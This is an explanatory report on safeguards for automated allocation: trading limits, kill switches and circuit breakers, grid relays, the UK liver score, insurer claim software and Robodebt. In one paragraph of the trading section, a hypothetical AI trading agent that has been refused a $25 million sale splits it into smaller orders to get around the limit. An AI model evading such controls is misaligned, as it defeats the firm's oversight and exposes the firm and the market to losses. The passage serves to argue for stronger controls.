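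In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, published a non-binding briefing on how it expects them to apply these rules. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) grew out of a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which Citigroup's mistaken basket set off. It treats a limit as a hard block only if traders cannot get around it by changing the setting or splitting the order. Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended, and ESMA suggests making traders take an active step to dismiss one, such as retyping the order.

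### One mistaken order

Suppose an AI trading agent at a fund is supposed to sell 10,000 shares at $25, worth $250,000. It misreads a figure and requests a sale of 1 million shares, worth $25 million. An execution algorithm splits the sale into 2,000 orders of 500 shares, worth $12,500 each, and sends one every second. In this example, the price stays at $25 and every order is filled. The limits below are invented, and each row shows what would happen with only that limit in place.

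| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole instruction | $5 million | Blocks the sale before any shares are sold |
| Value of each small order | $1 million | All 2,000 orders pass |
| Price of each order | Within 3% of the latest price | All 2,000 orders pass |
| Messages | 50 per second | All 2,000 orders pass |
| Execution throttle | 200 orders | Stops after 100,000 shares, in 3 minutes 20 seconds |
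| Fund's daily net sales | $10 million | Stops after 400,000 shares, in about 13 minutes |
| Broker's limit for the fund | $20 million | Stops after 800,000 shares, in about 27 minutes |

Only the check on the whole instruction prevents the mistake. The throttle lets through ten times the intended sale, and the broker's limit lets through 80 times the intended sale. The price limit would probably not help even if the price were falling, because it compares each order with the latest price, which earlier orders have already pushed down. For this reason, RTS 6 requires price checks over a period as well as on each order.

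A limit on total value lets through the same amount of money whatever the size of the orders, but the throttle counts orders, so the amount it lets through depends heavily on their size. If the algorithm sent 5,000 shares at a time, each order would be worth $125,000, far below the $1 million limit, and 200 of them would complete the mistaken sale.

ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the original instruction and to each smaller order it is split into, and to compare the running total of the smaller orders with the original. This comparison would have caught a fault like Knight's, where the router kept buying after customers' orders were complete. It would not catch the agent's mistake in the original instruction, because the smaller orders add up to exactly what the agent asked for.

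Unlike a simple program, an agent could also try to get around a refusal. If the firm's software rejected a $25 million sale and the agent still had the goal of completing it, the agent might try five instructions of $5 million each. The limit on daily sales would stop it after two. A firm that uses agents therefore needs limits that cover an agent's combined activity across accounts and brokers, and that the agent cannot change.

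Lower limits would catch more mistakes but would also block sales that the fund needs to make. A fund that wants to sell $12 million of shares after bad news would have to wait for someone to approve an exception while the price fell. Neither a fund's own limits nor its reviewers can detect that many other funds are selling the same share.

### Kill switches

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every venue it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Without that information, staff might have to stop every program to stop one faulty one, which would make them more hesitant to act.

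The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, and the monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. In the 2012 Knight incident, the firm's router averaged more than 7,000 trades every five seconds. A firm can respond faster by having a breached limit trigger the kill switch automatically, but a false alarm would then also stop its trading.

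A kill switch cannot reverse trades, and using it can create a new risk. Suppose a market maker has just bought $1 million of shares and has an open order to sell index futures as protection. The switch cancels that order. If the market then falls 3 percent, the firm could lose about $30,000, most of which the futures would have covered. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining positions, to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to test these plans every year.

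Loss limits have a similar problem. A limit that only blocks new orders leaves the firm holding its existing positions, but one that also sells them adds to the selling in the market. If many firms have set their limits at similar levels, the result may resemble the forced sales in crypto markets in October 2025.

### What the rules require for AI

RTS 6 does not mention AI, but most of its duties apply to any program that determines part of an order. Firms must test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from the live market, then release it with preset limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the venues it can use. Every year they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months. This check covers only capacity, so a system that makes bad trades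 can still pass it.

Firms also assess their own compliance every year. The risk department writes a validation report, internal auditors, if the firm has any, examine it, and senior managers approve it. ESMA wants regulators to check how these assessments deal with AI.

According to ESMA, if a program chooses the price, quantity or timing of an order, the firm is engaged in algorithmic trading and RTS 6 applies, even when a trader authorises each order. A program that only identifies trading opportunities is not covered, as long as the execution is not algorithmic. RTS 6 therefore does not apply to a fund manager who asks a chatbot what to sell and enters the order by hand, but it would apply if the manager used an execution algorithm to act on the same idea.

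ESMA also dealt with systems in which a learned model produces a trading signal and conventional software turns it into orders, often with no human intervention. Firms should set their pre-trade controls with the full range of possible signals in mind, including those from models that may give different answers to the same input. Nobody can list everything a language model might produce, so firms will probably have to set limits on the orders themselves that apply whatever the model recommends.

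ESMA considers it good practice to run new tests after changes such as retraining a model. It warned that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that compares each week's version only with the previous week's could miss this, so it also needs to compare the current version with the last one it tested fully.

A firm that buys an algorithm from another company remains fully responsible for following the rules. It must understand the product well enough to control it, help set the limits, and be able to suspend it without asking the supplier. If one company's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible. A commentary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, says it is unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant it only for outsourced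 trading. This uncertainty matters for AI agents because a broker receiving an agent's order may know nothing about the model that produced it.

ESMA also concluded that algorithms should be explainable, based on the RTS 6 requirement that compliance staff have a general understanding of how they work. CMS noted that many AI tools may not be explainable. A firm could explain what a large model can read, what it may trade and what limits apply to it, but not why it sold a particular share.

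Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money applied it. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in how firms documented, understood, tested and assessed the controls. Some firms had not documented who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. Some firms' simulations covered too few market scenarios. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing. Two firms had to give the regulator attestations, or formal assurances, that they would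 make the necessary improvements, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

The result is fairly reassuring about simple limits, but the FCA looked at only ten firms and relied on documents, data and meetings. It did not describe testing the controls with faulty orders. The findings on algorithms bought from other companies are the most worrying for AI, because few trading firms could build a large language model themselves.

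### Price bands for one security

The limit up-limit down (LULD) system prevents trades far from a security's recent price. American exchanges designed it after the 2010 flash crash, and the SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the system sets a price band around the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5 percent either side of that average for shares above $3 in the main indices of large companies, 10 percent for most other shares above $3, and further for cheaper shares.

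If a large company's reference price is $25, its shares can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer drops to $23.75, a 15-second limit state begins. Trading continues normally if, within those 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel their orders. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five, according to the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan's website. In 2010, Accenture shares traded at one cent, which should now be impossible during normal hours.

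In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a day, so roughly nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. The committee saw no need to recalibrate the bands, but its members are the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, and they run the system. Readers also cannot tell from their figures how far prices would have moved without the system.

Because the reference price follows the market down, a share can fall steadily without reaching the edge of its price band. Suppose a $25 share falls 1 percent every minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average lags about two and a half minutes behind the price, and the system updates the reference only when it would change by at least 1 percent. The price stays about 2.5 to 3.5 percent below the reference, so it never reaches the 5 percent edge. After 20 minutes the share has lost about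 18 percent without triggering a pause.

Trading can also stall without triggering an automatic pause. If the best bid is $23.50, below the band, and the best offer is $26, inside it, nobody can sell to the bidder, and the offer may be too expensive for anyone to buy. The plan calls this a straddle state, and the exchange may pause trading but does not have to. Straddle states occurred more than a million times in 2025, and some securities spent a significant part of the day in one.

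As exchanges prepared to trade almost around the clock, the SEC approved price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start date. The lower band is normally 20 percent below the closing price or the 7:45 p.m. price, whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20 percent above whichever is higher. The bands stay fixed overnight, so they limit even a slow slide. Reaching one does not trigger an automatic pause, but the listing exchange can halt trading in the share until the overnight session ends. The automatic limits matter more at those hours because fewer people are likely to be watching.

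Pauses in single securities were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when worries about China caused heavy selling at the opening in New York. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds that day. Most were in the funds, which hold baskets of shares but trade like single shares. Many shares had not opened or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not be sure what the baskets were worth. Some funds fell far more than the shares they held, and several paused, reopened and paused again.

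The pauses gave buyers time to return to each security, but they also broke some of the links between securities' prices that attract buyers. The exchanges later changed how trading opens and how it resumes after a pause. The S&P 500 fell only about 5 percent at its lowest point, too little to trigger the market-wide halt.

### Halting the whole market

American share trading halts when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close, according to CertFuel, a training site for brokers' exams. A 7 or 13 percent fall before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The flash crash of May 2010 did not reach the first threshold in force at the time, a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones. The S&P 500 fell more than 8 percent that afternoon, so today's rule would have halted the market.

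The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the pandemic. On three of those days it came within minutes of the opening. The index did not fall 13 percent on any of the four days, but it closed about 12 percent down on the 16th, so a halt does not guarantee a recovery. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied the four days and concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. Trading did resume in an orderly way each time, but the calming effect is harder to establish, because the Federal Reserve and the government were announcing emergency measures in the same weeks and no one can know how the market would have behaved without the halts.

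China's experience was much worse. Its new circuit breaker paused share trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. It took effect on 4 January 2016, and the index reached both thresholds that afternoon. On 7 January the index reached both within half an hour of the opening, hitting the second only a minute or two after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

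Chinese officials blamed a magnet effect, in which an approaching halt speeds up selling. An investor who might need cash that afternoon has a reason to sell before a halt, and others who expect such sales have a reason to sell even earlier. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, analyzes this effect with a mathematical model. In the model, the prospect of a halt lowers prices and raises volatility as the threshold gets close, which makes reaching the threshold more likely.

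Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether price limits draw prices toward them. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied individual shares in Taiwan, whose prices could not move more than 7 percent in a day. They found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices fell faster near the lower one. The American working group found little sign of a magnet effect in March 2020.

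The different designs may explain some of this. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, and the second one kept investors from selling until the next trading day. In the United States, six points separate the first halt from the second, and each lasts only 15 minutes, so investors have much less reason to rush to sell. China's market was also falling for other reasons, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

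AI trading agents could make the magnet effect stronger, because they can read the rules, calculate the distance to the threshold and act on it within seconds. An agent could also learn that prices often rebound after a halt and buy just before one. No experiment in the research on AI traders has yet included a circuit breaker, so nobody knows which response would be more common.

### A market-wide stop for faulty AI

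The market-wide stop that Breeden raised is still only an idea. She mentioned it in a single clause of her speech and did not explain how authorities would identify AI orders, who would call a stop, or what would happen to firms' positions. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made the idea sound closer to a plan.

It would be difficult to identify which orders to stop. An exchange knows which member firm sent an order, and RTS 6 requires that firm to know which algorithm it came from. But that algorithm is often a conventional one acting on a learned model's forecast. A stop covering every order influenced by a learned model would shut out many market makers. One limited to orders placed by AI agents would catch very few orders today, and it would miss people who sell by hand on a chatbot's advice. Firms would also have a reason to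 label their systems as something else to avoid the stop.

Someone would then have to decide that the models were faulty. A price fall looks much the same at first whether models are reacting to a false report or a true one, and the worst of the 2010 crash was over before officials could have met. An automatic trigger would be faster, but it would have to rely on something measurable, such as falling prices, which circuit breakers already use. The Bank of England does not run the stock exchange, and British law gives the FCA the power to suspend trading in a security. A global sell-off would also involve exchanges and regulators abroad, and sellers could move to any market that stayed open.

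Stopping AI orders removes buyers as well as sellers. Suppose an order book holds bids for 20,000 shares, 12,000 of them from AI systems. Other AI systems want to sell 5,000 shares, and people and conventional programs want to sell 10,000. The bids can absorb all 15,000. If AI orders are stopped, 10,000 shares are still for sale but bids remain for only 8,000, so the price falls further. If the AI systems had instead been selling 15,000 shares and bidding for only 2,000, the same stop would have helped. The authority would need to know whether AI systems were net buyers or net sellers.

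Firms would also be stuck with the positions they had when the stop began. A fund that has borrowed to buy shares may still face demands for more collateral, and a firm that had made only one of two offsetting trades would be unable to make the other. The authority could let AI systems send orders that reduce their positions. But if the models had all bought the same shares, the only orders allowed would be sales, which the stop was meant to prevent.

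Halting all trading avoids the labelling problem and the risk of removing only the AI buyers. American circuit breakers already do this for shares. A new halt would add more in markets that have no common one, such as currencies and many bonds, where dealers trade directly with clients. But it would be much harder to enforce there, because no single exchange can stop the trading.

A narrower power looks more practical. If a version of a model proved faulty, regulators could tell every firm using it to turn it off with the firm's own kill switch and manage the remaining positions under the plans that RTS 6 already requires. Regulators would need an up-to-date list of which firms use which models, and for what. The FCA found that most of the ten firms it reviewed kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but those firms mostly wrote their own. Such a recall would work for a bad software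 update, but it would do little against sound models from several companies that all reacted to the same news.

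## Allocating electricity, organs, care and benefits by machine

When a program allocates a critical resource, it matters how quickly the decision has to be made, whether anyone can reverse it, and who suffers if it is wrong. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash of May 2010, but a hospital cannot take back a transplanted liver, and a utility cannot undo a blackout.

| Decision | Time available | Can people reverse it? | Who bears an error | What a human check adds |
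|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting customers or power stations | Milliseconds to seconds | They can restore power, but not undo the harm of the outage | Everyone on that part of the grid | Good settings beforehand, and a careful restart |
| Offering a donated liver | 45 minutes per offer in Britain | Not after surgery | The patient passed over, who may never know | A surgeon can refuse an unsuitable liver |
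| Paying for medical care | Hours to weeks | A late payment, yes; missed treatment, often not | The patient | Medical facts that the claim form leaves out |
| Reclaiming a benefit | Weeks or months | Mostly, though debt and distress do damage meanwhile | The recipient | Payslips, and a chance to ask what happened |

### Electricity: protection that acts in milliseconds

A protection relay measures voltage, current or frequency and opens a switch when the reading passes a value that engineers have set. Relays on power lines usually cut off a short circuit in less than a tenth of a second. Others protect generators, or equipment in factories and data centres, from voltages that could ruin them. Each relay responds to conditions at its own connection, regardless of what thousands of other relays are doing.

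On 10 July 2024 this kind of equipment disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand from the American grid, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review*. PJM, the regional grid operator, places it in the Dominion zone, mostly in Virginia.

At about 7 p.m. a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a permanent short circuit. Most short circuits clear by themselves, so the line's controls automatically switched it back on several times from both ends, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The relays cleared each one correctly within 66 milliseconds, but each short circuit cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

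The data centres switched to their backup supplies to protect their computers. Many would have returned to the grid almost at once, but some had a control that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips in a minute, the control moves the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid and did not return for hours.

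Grid operators had not expected this. They plan for the sudden loss of a power station, but this time they suddenly had too much power. Frequency rose slightly, voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off equipment that had been supporting the voltage. No customers suffered a blackout.

A similar but larger incident followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected in Virginia after another fault that the grid's relays had cleared correctly. The loss of the first group of data centres raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM brought generation and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. Six days earlier, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such customers. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the rules on how large a disturbance a data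 centre must tolerate until 2027.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was far worse, cutting power to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published a report by a 49-member expert panel, which found no single cause. Voltage rose too high and generators disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further.

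The link between the two is reactive power, the part of an alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not absorb more when the voltage rose. Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and 435 is close to the level at which generators disconnect.

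Earlier that day, operators had damped swings in the power flows between Spain and the rest of Europe, but their measures left some lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. They had also disconnected shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because voltage dipped during the swings. By 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

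ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists the final events before the blackout. Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across several provinces a second later. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. The trade site Digital Substation puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the Granada loss.

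Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, operated in both countries. But it is designed to correct a shortage of power, and it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage.

Both official accounts describe equipment following fixed settings, and neither mentions AI. The expert panel found that many generators' protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. A person could have corrected those settings in the months before, but nobody could usefully have approved each disconnection that afternoon.

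The cascade resembles a flash crash in how it spreads. In a flash crash, a market maker cancels its bids to avoid a loss, which lowers the price and leads other firms to cancel theirs. A solar farm that disconnects to avoid damage similarly raises the voltage, causing other plants to disconnect. Each action makes sense for the owner of the equipment, but no single owner can stop the rest.

A grid recovers very differently from a market, because high voltage does not bring generators back the way a low share price eventually brings in buyers. Nor could anyone have paused the grid for five seconds, as happened with trading in Chicago in 2010, because a grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment. Engineers restarted the Iberian network piece by piece, and the work lasted into the following morning.

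Grid operators use AI mainly for less urgent jobs than split-second disconnections, which fixed-rule equipment still handles in 2026. Britain's system operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output, based on satellite images and weather data, to help plan how much other generation it needs. California's operator has tested a language-model tool that sorts reports of equipment outages. PJM has been working with Google and its sister company Tapestry on software to speed up the study of applications from new power plants. A bad solar forecast could leave too little generation ready, but operators can check it against actual output during the day, and they keep reserves for such errors.

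### Organs: how the British liver score works

Until 2018, each British transplant centre mostly chose which of its own patients would receive a liver from its area. NHS England's *Schedule 2* records that most centres gave priority to the sickest. Since March 2018, a national formula has ranked patients for most livers donated after brain-stem death. Centres still choose which patient receives a liver donated after the donor's heart has stopped.

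The formula calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, and another predicts how long they would live with this particular liver. Both predictions cover only the next five years. The score is the second prediction minus the first, and the patient with the highest score is offered the liver first.

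The most urgent cases bypass the score. About one in ten of the remaining livers, chosen at random, goes to a separate list for patients with less common conditions. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) gives a hospital 45 minutes to answer an offer and leaves the decision to the patient's surgeon. If the offer names a patient, the surgeon cannot accept the liver for somebody else. The surgeon can therefore refuse a bad liver but cannot correct the ranking.

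The five-year limit looks like a technical detail. Consider two invented patients, and suppose for simplicity that the predicted survival times are certain. If a patient would live *W* years without the transplant and *T* years with it, and the formula counts only the first *c* years, then

score = min(*T*, *c*) − min(*W*, *c*).

| | Patient A, aged 62 | Patient B, aged 32 | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
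| Survival without a transplant | 1 year | 3 years | |
| Survival with a transplant | 12 years | 35 years | |
| Score counting 5 years | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | A |
| Score counting 10 years | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | A |
| Score counting the whole lifetime | 12 − 1 = 11 | 35 − 3 = 32 | B |

The patients are the same in the last three rows. With a limit of five or ten years, both survive to the limit if they get the liver, so their ranking depends only on how long they would survive without it, which puts A first by exactly two years.

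The real score produced a very similar result. Researchers applied it to 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, among whom the younger and older groups had about equally severe disease. With a transplant, median predicted survival was almost the same for patients aged 60 or over (1,599 days) as for those aged 25 to 49 (1,573 days). Without one, it was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The older patients' median score was therefore nearly twice as high, at 1,317 against 706. Some younger patients would have had to become extremely ill to receive an offer, while older ones could score high enough for an offer before they were sick enough to qualify for a transplant.

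In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that a patient group had warned of this in 2015. The designers chose five years because longer records were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues also recount a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who discovered the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, no doctor could override it, and she had no means of appeal.

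A liver specialist in that investigation made the stronger claim that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority. The NHS rejected this, replying that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score and another 285 through other routes. The score therefore did not exclude young people entirely, but these totals do not show how long people waited. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

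There is a serious argument for putting A first. A will probably die within a year, while B may get another liver in time, in which case both live. Someone who thinks a donated organ should go to whoever is closest to death would also choose A. But the service described the score as a measure of benefit, so readers of that description would expect it to favour B.

The score also disadvantaged cancer patients. It predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, because the designers had fitted separate models to the two groups. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. A doctor would have found the prediction absurd, but only someone who ran both models on the same patient could have seen the fault.

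Even so, the scheme may well have saved lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after transplants did not worsen. The later record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6 and 12 percent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10 to 11 percent before the scheme. The service moved from regional to national sharing when it introduced the formula, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement.

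The same review records a software fault much like Knight Capital's, though with milder known effects. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver program, which altered how many patients appeared in its rankings. Staff removed the change after eight days.

The health service has changed the score but has not yet made the change younger patients most wanted. It updated the models in October 2022, partly to correct the bias against cancer patients, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. A full review followed in 2025. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), several patient charities asked for an independent check of the formula and an explanation the public could follow.

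The review's draft recommended a score based on need, with additional measures such as quality of life, and said that age should not be included without adjustment. It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support welcomed these proposals in *NLOS* but complained that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow, so the age reform was still only planned at the start of 2026.

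### Care: a doctor's name on the refusal

In March 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it justified. Claims that did not match went into a batch for refusal, which a doctor could sign off without opening a patient's file.

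Cigna replied that this was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it handled inexpensive routine claims after patients had received the care. If so, nobody went untreated because of a refusal, though some people received a bill. Automatically applying a published list of covered diagnoses might be a reasonable way to process claims for cheap tests. But the doctor's signature would then suggest a medical judgment that nobody had made. Many American states expect a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and no doctor can do that in 1.2 seconds.

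UnitedHealth's nH Predict program compares patients leaving hospital with past cases and estimates how long they will need a nursing home or rehabilitation. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company. They alleged that it had used the estimates to stop paying too early for care that people in its Medicare Advantage plans were still receiving. Private insurers run these plans under Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth said that the program only guides staff and families, and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

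The lawsuit offered weak evidence for its claim that the program had a 90 percent error rate. The figure came from appeals, of which patients won more than nine in ten, but the families also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. People with the strongest cases are more likely to appeal, so their success rate is weak evidence of the error rate among all refusals. Doctors with no stake in the result could estimate that rate far better by examining a random sample of refusals. The low appeal rate does suggest that appeals catch few of the program's errors.

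In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims, mostly because Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but let the families pursue UnitedHealth for breach of contract. The ruling did not settle how much influence the program had. The health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. This suggests that the program may have had considerable influence, since staff with such a target have little practical freedom to disagree with its predictions.

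California responded with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It forbids insurers to let AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical question, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Software may still sort and summarize cases and approve care. The law does not govern Medicare, a federal programme.

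The duty to consider the individual patient is more useful than the requirement to involve a doctor, because Cigna already had doctors signing its refusals. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, and an insurer could still give its doctors too many cases to read properly. Inspectors would need to see how long reviewers spend, which documents they open and how often they overrule the software. Automation bias would remain a problem even with a lighter workload.

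In January 2026, Medicare began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Providers can ask for approval beforehand or have the claim reviewed before payment. The trial excludes emergency care, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse.

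The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, so they gain from refusals even though a clinician signs each one. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of their work and can audit their decisions, and providers may resubmit a rejected request as often as they like. Whether these safeguards are enough depends largely on who pays the clinicians and sets their workload. WISeR runs until the end of 2031, long enough to learn what happened to patients whose treatment the companies refused.

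### Benefits: Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used simpler arithmetic than any of these systems. Australians on benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The government compared those reports with annual income data from the tax office. When the two did not match and the recipient did not supply other evidence, the program divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

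This gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, loses her job and claims a benefit for the remaining 16. The benefit, in this simplified example, is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She earns nothing while she claims, so she is entitled to the full A$500. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight. On that figure she should have received only

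500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The program concludes that the government overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$7,200 in total, when her real debt is zero.

Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and often asked employers for payroll records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Some had to find payslips from several years earlier, and some never received the government's letter because it went to an old address. Phone staff could tell that a debt was wrong, but they had little power to fix the method that produced it.

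One human check worked, but only for people who appealed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not challenge the rulings, but it kept averaging income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them.

The government conceded in a test case in November 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million. The government repaid the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In 2023, a royal commission that had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism,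 neither fair nor legal".

Its report also showed that the main failure came before the program ran. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but officials went ahead, so a better program would still have calculated unlawful debts.

A learned model can fail in a different way, by biasing the people who review its output. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) examined software that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare-benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. The software treated a foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials reviewed the high-scoring claims by hand, but the system did not give them the reasons for a score. They had a person's file and a warning that something might be wrong with it, which would encourage a reviewer to look for faults.

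### Whether human allocators do better

People have long allocated these resources inconsistently. American disability claims go to examiners more or less at random, and in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), Maestas, Mullen and Strand found that the result depended on the examiner for about 23 percent of applicants. In Britain, when transplant teams chose among their own patients, their priorities could differ from those of a hospital in the next region, and patients had no formula to criticize.

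A formula is easier to check for bias than a doctor's past decisions, which nobody can rerun with one fact changed. Researchers can run a formula on thousands of cases and see whom it favours, as the Edinburgh study did for the liver score. Obermeyer and colleagues did the same in 2019 for a program that chose American patients for extra medical help. The program relied on predicted costs, which put Black patients at a disadvantage because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The researchers calculated that correcting for this would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

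This advantage exists only if someone outside the organization can access the formula and the data. For years, patients learned little about how the liver score affected them. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that even the official investigators struggled to get good data from Spanish companies.

Mistakes in a formula also affect more people. An unfair examiner harms the people whose cases they handle, and colleagues may decide similar cases differently. Robodebt applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people. This is another example of correlated behaviour, caused by one program rather than many similar ones.

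Human discretion can help people whom a formula overlooks. PSC Support, which represents people with a liver disease typically diagnosed in the twenties or thirties, wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new score has proved fair. It calls this arrangement a lifeline for some of its patients. Other patients may lose out as a result, but they are harder to identify.

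Human bias is therefore a good reason not to assume that the old system was fair, but it does not excuse the faults of a particular formula. Robodebt's check was faster than the one it replaced but, unlike the old one, could not find the truth. Some evidence suggests that the liver scheme did better than what it replaced, and the remedy there is to fix its treatment of age while keeping national sharing.

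### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

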